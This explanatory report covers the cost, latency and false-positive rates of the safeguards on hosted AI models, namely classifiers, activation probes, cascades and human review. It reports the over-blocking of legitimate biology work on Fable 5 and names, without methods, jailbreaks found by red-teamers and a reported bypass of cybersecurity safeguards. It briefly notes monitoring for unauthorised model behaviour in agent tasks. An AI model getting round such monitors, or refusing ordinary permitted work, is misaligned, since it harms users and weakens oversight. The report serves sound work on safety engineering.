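# Compute cost, latency and false positives of safeguards on hosted AI models

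## The safeguards on a hosted model and the four costs they carry

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's servers, or on those of a cloud company that works with the provider. People reach it through an app or through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both sell access this way. Because every request and answer passes through machines the provider controls, the provider can check both for dangerous use, such as help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a company's network. Providers call these checks safeguards.

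Safeguards use computing power, can delay answers, stop some people whose work is harmless, and flag cases that a person then has to review. How strict a provider makes its checks depends largely on how much of each burden it will accept.

### From request to answer

A tenant asks a hosted model why she should never mix bleach and ammonia when cleaning her bathroom. Someone else asks it for instructions for making a nerve agent. The provider wants to answer the first request and withhold an answer to the second, without a person looking at either.

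A safeguard can act as soon as the request comes in. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that scores text for a defined kind of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves Claude models, either prompted or specially trained, and several can run at once, each for a different harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that family of models, describes a two-tier system in which a fast classifier first picks out messages that touch on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. The tenant's question might well count as chemistry, but a flag at this stage only passes the message to a slower and more careful model, which works out whether the response falls into a forbidden category. It is now common to check every message with a classifier that uses little compute and reserve a more compute-intensive check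 for the suspicious ones.

The next safeguard is the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline certain requests. It may respond to the nerve-agent question with a sentence or two declining to help. For biology, OpenAI keeps this training separate from the training of its classifiers, so that a weakness in one layer is less likely to appear in the other.

A safeguard can also act while the model is writing its answer. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most apps show them to the user as they appear. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier built at Anthropic that scores the request alone, then scores the growing answer in batches, each time together with the request. The request is included because some answers look harmless without it. A probe is a very small classifier that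 reads the protected model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes to produce each token. The model computes these numbers anyway, so reading them adds little computation. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, a worrying pattern in the activations pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content. The text then resumes or stops for good.

When a safeguard flags a request, the provider can block it or send it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Anthropic can also add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's words, to steer the answer away from harm. Anthropic may also warn the user or close the account. OpenAI may put the account under stricter blocking or invite the user to apply to a programme that gives verified professionals a model with fewer blocks.

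Providers can also analyze conversations after they end, which helps because some misuse is invisible in any single exchange. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that traffic is kept for a time, instead of each interaction being checked and discarded, because the most sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. One technique summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for a pattern across the account. Another has the model assess its own response. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a short instruction follows each of Claude's responses, and Claude returns a compact verdict with the type of harm, whether it refused, and a priority score for human review. This kind of check runs too late to withhold the response it assesses,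 but it can find accounts and patterns that deserve attention.

Human review comes last, and few conversations reach it. At OpenAI, accounts that cross a set level of risk may go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a person. Anthropic argues for keeping people involved even as automated review improves, because they confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms.

### A refusal by the model and a block by a classifier

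*UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, counts a "model-level refusal" when the model writes that it declines, and a "system-level refusal" when the surrounding system stops the request and returns an error or nothing at all. A person asking about nerve agents is refused in both cases.

Developers can see the difference in the data they get back. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page of its developer documentation, explains that a classifier block comes back as a technically successful response with the stop reason "refusal". The response usually names a policy area, such as biology or cybersecurity. If the block came before any output, the content is empty. If it came partway through, the developer should discard the partial output. The label "refusal" is slightly misleading, since the model itself may not have refused anything.

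For cost, the most important difference between trained refusals and classifiers is what a provider must do to change them. A trained refusal comes from the model's weights, the numbers set by training. A developer who wants the model to refuse slightly fewer questions about household chemicals has to train it further, then check that its behaviour elsewhere has not changed. A classifier produces a score, and the system acts when that score passes a threshold. The provider can adjust the threshold to change what gets through without changing the protected model. Cunningham and colleagues chose their threshold by running classifiers over WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and finding the value at which the system would refuse a chosen share of them.

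OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a partial exception, a model whose own refusals can become more conservative for users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. A provider can therefore adjust a setting inside the model too, but OpenAI had to train that ability in beforehand. The model's refusals and the production classifiers are still distinct enough that OpenAI measures Astra's refusals with the classifiers switched off.

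### Right and wrong flags

A classifier can be right in two ways and wrong in two. "Positive" here means only that the system flagged something.

| | The system flags it | The system lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless: why not mix bleach and ammonia? | False positive | True negative |
| Harmful: how do I make a nerve agent? | True positive | False negative |

Suppose the classifier scores questions from 0 to 1, giving the bleach question 0.2 and the nerve-agent question 0.9. Any threshold between those scores, such as 0.5, allows the first and blocks the second. A threshold of 0.1 blocks both, and one of 0.95 allows both. In real traffic, the scores of harmless and harmful questions overlap. A toxicologist and a would-be poisoner can ask questions that get the same score, and then no threshold handles both correctly. As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests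 that are probably harmless.

Thresholds can also affect how much compute the checks need. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on safeguards for Google's models, describes a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. Cases that score between the two go on to a language model that uses more compute than the probe, so a wider gap between the thresholds increases the total compute.

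Three rates describe how a classifier performs across all traffic, and people easily confuse them. In an invented example, 10 out of 10,000 requests are harmful. The classifier flags 8 of those 10 and 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones.

- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the system flags, rightly or wrongly: 48 out of 10,000, or 0.48%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that it flags: 40 out of 9,990, or about 0.4%.
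- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 8 out of 48, or one in six.

A classifier that flags fewer than 1% of harmless users can still be wrong in five out of six flags, because harmful requests in the example are so rare that even a small fraction of harmless requests outnumbers them.

The flag rate is the easiest of the three to obtain because the provider only has to count flagged requests. The other two require someone to judge which requests were harmless, and experts may disagree about some of them, such as a question from a toxicologist. Published figures need careful reading for this reason and because the terminology is loose. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, use "refusal rate" and "flag rate" for the same figure, which doesn't measure how many of the blocked users had done nothing wrong.

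### Who bears the four costs

The provider initially pays for the computing power that safeguards use. Each classifier is an AI model and needs processors that could otherwise serve customers. OpenAI writes that monitoring every use of Astra that involves tools has a "significant compute cost", although this monitoring is aimed more at unauthorised behaviour by the model than at misuse by its users. Customers bear some of the expense because they pay for certain requests that a classifier blocked. Anthropic does not charge for its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let businesses keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, but a business that does so pays its cloud company to store and move the data. Anthropic also advises companies that build products on Claude to consider their own safeguards, including extra filters and internal human review.

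Safeguards can delay an answer before the first word, if a check on the request has to finish first, or partway through, when the text pauses. Fallback to a second model can add to the delay, since the user waits for the first model's failed attempt before the second begins. For an agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, the interruption may be worse than a pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that extra checks can "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". When the monitor for unauthorised behaviour halts a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the next action before work continues, while a task running through the API stops. A provider can avoid the delay by running a check after the answer has gone out, but then the check can't prevent that answer from reaching anyone.

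Blocking harmless work also affects end users, some much more than others. The tenant who asks about bleach loses one answer and can look it up elsewhere. A virologist or a security engineer can be blocked repeatedly, because their routine work resembles the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it wanted to release the model for everything else. Businesses that have built products on the model are affected too, since their customers see the product as having failed. The provider presumably loses some customers as well, though that loss is harder to see than a bill for processors.

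The fourth cost is staff time. The provider usually pays people to review the conversations that its classifiers flag. At the precision in the invented example, five of every six conversations they opened would be harmless. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's own staff receive the automated flags and review them instead. Many of the businesses that Anthropic consulted wanted this because the law restricts who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Specialists also spend time on the classifiers. To narrow the biology block on Fable 5, Anthropic's staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, preparing new training data and testing the result.

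### Changing the safeguards after release

A provider can change any of these arrangements after a model goes on sale. The weights and classifiers stay on servers that the provider or its partner runs, so a new threshold or classifier applies to the next request without users installing anything. A developer that publishes a model's weights for download can't do this for the copies, because whoever runs a copy decides whether to use a classifier. *UniSAFE* found no sign of working safety filters on any of the open-source models it tested.

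The same control lets a provider offer one model to different people on different terms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and released Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Fable 5 also shows that safeguards can change a lot in one summer, becoming stricter in one area and looser in another. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way past its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block that method, accepting that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In August, Anthropic deployed a retrained biology classifier, and Fable 5 began answering many everyday health questions that it had been passing to a weaker model.

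## The computing cost of classifiers and how it fell

A provider has to check every exchange to find the few it should block, so the compute used by safeguards grows with traffic. In early 2025, Anthropic's classifiers for chemical-weapons content added an estimated 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model they protected. A year later, Anthropic put the overhead of a newer system at about 1%. The largest part of the saving came from reusing numbers that the protected model had already computed.

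### What one check costs

A language model's size is its number of parameters, or weights. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. This estimate leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, but it is good enough for comparing models. A separate classifier that reads everything the protected model reads and writes adds computation roughly in proportion to its size. A classifier a quarter as large as the protected model adds about 25%, and one of equal size doubles the total.

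Among Google's downloadable Gemma 3 models, for example, the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion operations per token and the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 54 billion. Using the smaller model to check the larger one would therefore add about 15% to the computation.

A linear probe takes the activations that the large model has already computed, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the 27-billion-parameter model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so a probe on all of them needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. That is about 21,000 times fewer than the small Gemma model needs. The exact dimensions hardly matter, since a probe ten times larger would still need about 2,000 times fewer operations than the small model.

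### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The 23.7% figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team at Anthropic. Their "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model used the list to write many harmless and harmful examples, and the team trained classifiers on them. One classifier checked the request. Another checked only the answer, updating its score at every token so that the system could stop the answer partway through.

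The team's prototype needed a lot of computing power because its classifiers were as large as the model they protected, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet used for both. It also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic conceded in its February 2025 announcement that such a system might not be practical to deploy.

For the next version, the team built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, added many more kinds of harmless content to the constitution and reset the thresholds. In a test set of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The share of ordinary conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points.

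Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% overhead from prices and token counts instead of measuring processor time. In 1,000 real exchanges, the average request had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. The team priced the tokens that each model would read and write at Anthropic's API rates. The request classifier read the whole request and wrote a single token, while the answer classifier wrote nothing. Nearly all the overhead therefore came from a small model rereading long requests.

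The 0.38-point rise amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant. It comes from a system whose constitution covered only chemical weapons. When the team used the same method with a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of production traffic.

Running even smaller separate classifiers on all traffic would have saved more compute but weakened protection. The team trained classifiers from models of five sizes and found that the larger ones caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

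### Reusing the protected model's work

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, another team at Anthropic, looked for a way to reduce the computing cost in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. On prompts about biological weapons, they compared separately trained classifiers, which needed 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much compute as the largest model in the study, with classifiers that reused that model's internal computations.

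Their best probe performed somewhere between the 2% and 9% classifiers, with almost no extra computation. Another method reused the whole large model except for its last layer, which the team retrained to recognise harmful prompts. This method performed about as well as the 25% classifier. The team gave only an illustrative guess of the extra computation it needs, 4.25%, because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret.

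None of the test attacks was designed specifically to defeat these classifiers. The team produced about 4,000 by altering a fixed set of dangerous questions, and took another 2,500 from people who had been attacking Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Someone attacking a probe directly might do better, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues thought probes could be more vulnerable than separate classifiers because they are inside the model under attack. The next study tested a probe against paid attackers.

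### Four systems compared

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, describes how Anthropic's design developed over four systems. Anthropic paid outsiders to red-team each system, that is, to attack it to find weaknesses. The red-teamers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

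| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The compute column covers only the safeguards. The first system, a rebuilt version of the 2025 design, is set at 100.

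The exchange classifier increased the compute the safeguards used by half. A small internal model had checked the answers in the first system, and a model the size of Claude Haiku now read them. But red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often. The change needed no new training method, because Anthropic's existing request classifier also worked when the team gave it the answer to read.

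The cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4. A classifier about a third the size of the main one checked every exchange and passed roughly 10% of them on to the main classifier. The first stage can wrongly flag a fair number of harmless exchanges, because they get a second check instead of a refusal. The rate of serious vulnerabilities barely changed. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on most questions in a field, but finding them took a lot of effort and automated tools.

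In the last system, a probe replaced the small first-stage classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the total compute used fell by another factor of eight. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 queries.

The rates in the vulnerability column are less certain than their five decimal places suggest, because they are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 findings. With a single finding, the last system's true rate could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about 0.028, a range that includes every other rate in the column. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests. There is good evidence that the compute required fell by a large factor without an obvious loss of protection, but much weaker evidence that the system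 using the least compute is also the hardest to break.

The drop in refusals is also smaller than the usual comparison implies. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the rebuilt 2025 system already refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the last system refused slightly more than the cascade before it. Compute savings were far larger than any improvement in refusals.

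### The arithmetic of a cascade

The cost of a cascade follows a short formula:

cost = c1 + e × c2

Here c1 is the compute needed to run the first check on an exchange, c2 is the compute needed to run the second, and e is the escalation rate. The first check runs on every exchange, and the second runs only on those that are escalated.

In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per input as the larger second one, and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the large classifier on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units, or 43% as much. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so passing on 5% of traffic instead would only reduce the total to 0.383.

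It therefore made sense to replace the small classifier. With a probe in its place, c1 is close to zero and the computing cost is about 0.055 × c2, roughly an eighth of 0.433. That matches the measured fall from 27.8 to 3.5 almost exactly, so the last saving seems to come almost entirely from the design. The escalation rate also matters much more with a probe, because halving it nearly halves the total computing cost.

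The earlier reduction in compute, from 150 to 27.8, had more than one cause. By the formula, the cascade alone should cut compute by a factor of about 2.3. Cunningham and colleagues report that their updated second-stage classifier already needed only a third of the compute of the old exchange classifier, because it used a newer underlying model and a more efficient inference pipeline. Multiplying 2.3 by 3 gives 6.9, but the reported total is 5.4. Rounding may explain some of the gap. Judging by the reported total, newer models and engineering contributed a factor of at least 2.3, about as much as the cascade.

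The compute used by the classifiers fell from 150 to 3.5, a factor of about 43. Newer models and engineering account for a factor of roughly 2.3, the cascade for another 2.3, and the probe for about 8. Another provider that copied the design could expect the same reductions from the cascade and the probe if its traffic were similar. Its reduction from newer models and engineering would depend on how efficient its systems already were.

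### Training a probe for streamed text

A first check that uses little compute is useful only if it doesn't escalate too many answers. This is difficult with streamed text because the probe produces a new score at every token, so a long answer creates hundreds of chances for a false alarm. If a probe wrongly flagged one harmless token in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 45% of harmless 600-token answers. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training to reduce these false alarms.

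The probe averages its scores over the last 16 tokens. A score above zero leans towards "harmful" and one below zero towards "harmless". Suppose that 15 tokens in a harmless chemistry lesson score −4 and one alarming word scores +8. Without averaging, the probe would rate the exchange as almost certainly harmful at that word. The average is −3.25, which is still well below zero. In a harmful passage, many neighbouring tokens should score high, so the average rises. Sixteen tokens worked about best, and much longer windows made the probe worse. In production, Anthropic uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because the system then has to store only one number between tokens.

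The other change is in how training corrects the probe's mistakes. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the exchange before it is complete. For example, two answers might open with the same paragraph on the history of nerve agents, after which one discusses a treaty and the other gives production instructions. The shared paragraph is harmless, but it is labelled "harmless" in one example and "harmful" in the other. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph, and many harmless answers would then look suspicious.

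The team therefore weighted each position in the text by the exponential of its averaged score. With their setting, a position that scores +2 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −4. The probe can now score the history paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, even when production instructions follow. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting discourages false alarms. If the probe gives a passage a high harm score, that passage dominates the penalty, and training pushes its score down sharply.

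In tests on about 7,000 red-team exchanges, each change helped, and the two together worked best. The team set every probe to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so the improvement showed up as fewer successful attacks. A provider could raise the threshold to trade some of that improvement for fewer false alarms. Reading every layer of the model also helped, and the best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It performed nearly as well as the separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A provider with many chemists among its customers would presumably escalate a larger share of requests and pay more for computing.

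After escalation, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −4, the result is −0.7, and a system with its threshold at zero would let the exchange continue. The team kept the probe's score because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers agreed with each other more closely, so combining them helped less. In production, the system escalated about 5.5% of traffic and refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received.

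### What a 1% overhead means

Anthropic says the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed for Claude Opus 4.0's traffic, but does not show the calculation. The published figures give a similar result. The final system uses 3.5% as much compute as the rebuilt 2025 system, and the original 2025 system added 23.7%, so multiplying the two gives 0.8%. This is only a rough check, because the rebuilt system used a different answer classifier and guarded a different model.

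The percentage also depends on the size of the protected model, so the overhead is proportionally larger for a provider's small, cheap models than for its flagship. If the second-stage classifier were as large as the protected model, escalating 5.5% of traffic would add about 5.5% to compute. If the protected model were five times the classifier's size, the same checks would add about 1.1%.

For a provider that spends $1 billion a year running its models, a 1% overhead costs $10 million a year and a 23.7% overhead costs $237 million. A provider that is short of processors may care more about capacity. At a 23.7% overhead, about 19 of every 100 processors in use would be running checks, compared with one in 100 at a 1% overhead. A large provider seems very unlikely to leave its best model unprotected to save $10 million a year, but it might well do so to save $237 million.

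The 1% figure covers only protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Checks for other harms would add their own second stages, though they could share the activations that the probes read.

### Google's probes and OpenAI's reasoning monitor

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a similar design from Google for a different danger, requests for help with cyberattacks. Its probes read only the user's side of the conversation. The researchers compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized model prompted to act as a classifier. Their error measure combined missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. Flash scored 2.04% and the researchers' chosen probe scored 2.64%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

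A cascade in which the probe ran first and Flash handled only uncertain cases did better than either alone. Its error fell below that of Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which corresponds to an escalation rate of around 2% by the cascade formula. The error was lowest when Flash received about 8% of cases, and sending more made the results worse. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw the same effect in their cascades. They attributed this to the two checks making different errors, so that the first removes many false alarms the second would have raised. Google's error bars are wide and often overlap, so the cost difference is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

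The Google team's main difficulty was that Gemini accepts very long prompts. A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in long text, because the harmless text outweighed the attack in the average. The chosen probe took the highest score from any window of ten tokens and missed 3%. Anthropic's solution for streamed answers similarly looks for a short stretch that stands out. Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini products, but the paper gives costs from experiments, so there is no production figure to compare with Anthropic's 1% overhead.

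OpenAI's first check has traditionally selected content by topic, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's probe flags exchanges that seem dangerous. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) describes the second check, a model called Safety Reasoner that evaluates the selected content against a detailed written policy. A question about how vaccines work should clear Anthropic's first check but go on to the second at OpenAI. OpenAI's escalation rate is therefore at least roughly the share of traffic on the chosen topic, which could be considerable for biology.

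The second check also uses more compute, because a reasoning model generates its reasoning before giving a verdict. In Sharma and colleagues' own comparison, a pair of classifiers prompted to reason generated an average of about 480 tokens per exchange, compared with about 600 in the answer they were checking.

OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. Anthropic's first-generation classifiers added 23.7% to the protected model's compute, which is about 19% of the total, so OpenAI's highest figure in 2025 was in the same range. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because OpenAI's is a maximum, includes image and video generation, and covers many kinds of harm.

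This use of compute gives OpenAI flexibility, because its staff can rewrite the policy and the reasoning model applies the new version without retraining. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes that new models often launch with stricter policies and more compute for applying them, and that OpenAI adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the models. A high share of compute at launch may therefore be partly temporary. A trained classifier can be the better choice once a policy is settled. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy.

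The designs have since moved closer together. With GPT-5.6, in July 2026, OpenAI was also monitoring activations on its two larger models.

### Costs outside inference

These percentages leave out the work of building the classifiers, some of which is also computing. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their classifiers on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Claude models wrote these prompts and then altered them, for example by translating them. For the 2025 classifiers, Anthropic also used one model to write answers to its invented requests and another to remove any refusals among them.

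Probes take little compute to train once the activations exist, but producing and moving the activations can be difficult. Anthropic's probes read every layer, which produces so much data that the team found it faster to recompute the activations than to store them. Google's probes read a single layer, so its researchers saved the activations to disk and reused them. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the best result. Training on prompts of up to a million tokens took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones, so the team looked for a design that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones.

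Of these checks, probes take the least compute to run, but a provider has to train the probe again and choose a new threshold for each new model. This is because a probe depends on the activations of one particular model, and a new model arranges its activations differently. A separate classifier reads text, so a provider can in principle move it from one model to the next. OpenAI also adapts its safeguards to what each model can do.

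Red-teaming takes the most human effort. Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team the 2025 prototype. Of these, 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours, and Anthropic paid them a total of $95,000. In a public demonstration of the improved system in February 2025, the more successful participants spent roughly another 3,700 hours, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes. For the later systems, it raised the top reward for a single attack from $15,000 to as much as $35,000.

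The two programmes of early 2025 together paid out $150,000, or 1% of a $15 million inference bill. The salaries of the people who ran them and built the classifiers must have come to far more, but those don't depend on how many requests a provider serves. A small provider spreads the cost of the same work over far fewer requests, so building a safeguard may well cost it more than running one.

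## The delay that checks add to an answer

A check adds delay only when the answer has to wait for its result, however much computing power the check uses. A small classifier that must finish before the model starts writing delays every answer, while a much larger one can run alongside the model without adding a noticeable delay.

### Time to first token, time per token and total time

Engineers describe the speed of a streamed answer with three numbers. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and seeing the first piece of text. Time per token is the gap between one token and the next. Total time is the wait for the complete answer:

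total time = time to first token + (number of tokens − 1) × time per token

Suppose a model shows its first token after 400 milliseconds (ms) and another every 20 ms. A 300-token answer, a few paragraphs long, takes 400 + 299 × 20 = 6,380 ms, or about 6.4 seconds.

A check on the request lengthens the time to first token but doesn't slow the tokens that follow. In this example, an 80 ms check would make the first word appear 20% later and the whole answer finish about 1% later. A probe that reads the answer as the model generates it mainly lengthens the time per token. If it added 1 ms to each token, the first word would appear almost on time and the last would be 0.3 seconds late. A check that runs after the answer has been sent adds no delay unless it takes processors that the model needs.

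A person reading an answer as it streams mostly notices the time to first token, while a program that needs the complete answer before it can act is affected only by the total time.

### Four arrangements on one timeline

The table uses the same model and a separate classifier that takes 80 ms per check. In the last two rows, the classifier checks the answer after every 50 tokens while the model keeps generating.

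| Arrangement | First text appears | Answer complete | Answer text the user can see before a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the request, then start the model | 480 ms | 6,460 ms | All of it |
| Check the request while the model starts | 400 ms | 6,380 ms | All of it |
| Hold back the answer in chunks | 1,460 ms | 6,460 ms | None |
| Stream at once and cut off later | 400 ms | 6,380 ms | Just over 50 tokens |

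Checking the request first is the simplest arrangement, and a blocked request uses none of the main model's computing power. But every user waits the extra 80 ms, and the classifier doesn't check the answer, so a harmful answer to a harmless-looking request still reaches the user.

The provider can remove the delay by starting the model and the check at the same time. The model needs 400 ms to produce its first token, so only a check slower than that delays the text. With a 792 ms check, the first text would appear 392 ms late, but the 20 tokens the model had written by then would appear together and the answer would still finish on time. The provider wastes some computing power on requests it then blocks, but this hardly matters if it blocks only 0.05% of traffic, as Anthropic's latest published system does.

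Of the four arrangements, only holding back the answer lets the classifier approve all the text before the user sees it. The model finishes its first 50 tokens at 1,380 ms and the check ends at 1,460 ms, so the user waits over a second longer for the first word, but the complete answer is only 80 ms late. With 10-token chunks, the first text would appear at 660 ms, but the classifier would have to run 30 times instead of six. If the classifier flags the fourth 50-token chunk, the user is left with 150 tokens that may end partway through a sentence or a computer program. The approved chunks may also turn out to be part of a harmful answer, since the opening of a dangerous recipe can look like textbook chemistry.

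Streaming an answer without waiting for the classifier feels fastest, but harmful text can appear on screen before the classifier flags it. The app can then delete the text, but someone may already have saved a copy. How serious this is depends on the type of harm, since fifty tokens are enough for an insult or a stolen card number but seldom for usable weapons instructions. Users also get unfinished answers when the classifier stops a response partway.

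OpenAI combines the last two arrangements on the larger GPT-5.6 models by pausing only suspicious answers. Average delay describes such a system poorly. If 2% of answers paused for one second and the rest did not pause, the average delay would be 20 ms, although no answer would be delayed by that amount.

Some cloud companies let customers choose whether to wait for the checks. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud describes a default mode that holds text back until the filters have checked it. Customers can instead choose an "asynchronous filter", which streams text immediately and checks it in the background. Microsoft promises a warning within roughly 1,000 characters of the offending text in this mode. That is about 250 English tokens, so most of the answer in the example above could be on the screen by then. Microsoft advises customers who choose this mode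 to build their own way of removing flagged text. Amazon's documentation describes a similar pair of modes for Bedrock Guardrails, the filters on its AI cloud service. The asynchronous one can't mask personal information, presumably because the text has already been sent.

### How long the checks take

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) timed three separate classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU. WildGuard took 50 ms, Llama Guard 3 took 74 ms and ShieldGemma took 90 ms. A probe took about 4 ms when it used computation that the protected model was already doing, and 26 ms when the model had to run just for the probe.

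The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probe ran on a laptop GPU and read models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. But a large gap should remain with larger models, since the probe still reuses the protected model's computation. Most of the probe's 4 ms probably goes on copying the numbers out of the model, because so little arithmetic should take much less time.

Classifiers that write out their reasoning take much longer. GuardReasoner, for example, writes about 270 tokens of reasoning, one at a time, before its verdict. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, trained a classifier to reason without writing. RealGuard feeds its internal state back into itself instead of writing a token, and determines when to stop, up to a limit of six rounds. The 8-billion-parameter (8B) version needed 1.6 rounds on average. The three sizes of RealGuard took 27, 49 and 57 ms, compared with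 792 ms for GuardReasoner 8B.

RealGuard has a separate small model that writes an explanation, on request, of why the classifier flagged something. This takes about another 245 ms, but the user doesn't wait for it because it happens only when someone audits a decision.

### Why published figures disagree

Two other papers give very different times for GuardReasoner 8B. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) report about 32 ms per prompt. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) report about 4,400 ms, 139 times as long, for a version they trained themselves. Times for WildGuard also vary widely, and *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest.

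| Measured by | GPU | Prompts processed together | GuardReasoner 8B | WildGuard 7B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrao and colleagues | RTX 6000 Pro | All test sets in one run | 32 ms | 6 ms | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Not named | 8 | 792 ms | 74 ms | 29 ms |
| Llorente-Saguer | RTX 3090 | Not stated | – | 50 ms | 74 ms |
| Sai and colleagues | H100 | Not stated | 4,408 ms | – | 111 ms |
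| Majhi and colleagues | A100 | 1 | – | 418 ms | – |

Most of the disagreement over GuardReasoner probably comes from batching. A GPU has to load the model's weights from memory to produce a token, but it can then apply them to many prompts in little extra time. Suppose a GPU takes 4 seconds to check 128 prompts together. That is 31 ms per prompt, which measures the GPU's throughput, but every user waits the full 4 seconds.

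The 32 ms figure must be a measure of this kind. GuardReasoner generated an average of 286 tokens per prompt, and 286 tokens in 32 ms is about 9,000 tokens a second, far faster than one GPU can generate a single text with a model of this size. The figure measures capacity, although Ferrao and colleagues call it latency and argue that a classifier's latency directly delays responses. A provider can use it to work out how many GPUs to buy. At 32 ms per prompt, checking 1,000 requests a second would take about 32 GPUs. The fastest classifier in the same paper took 4.7 ms per prompt, so five would be enough.

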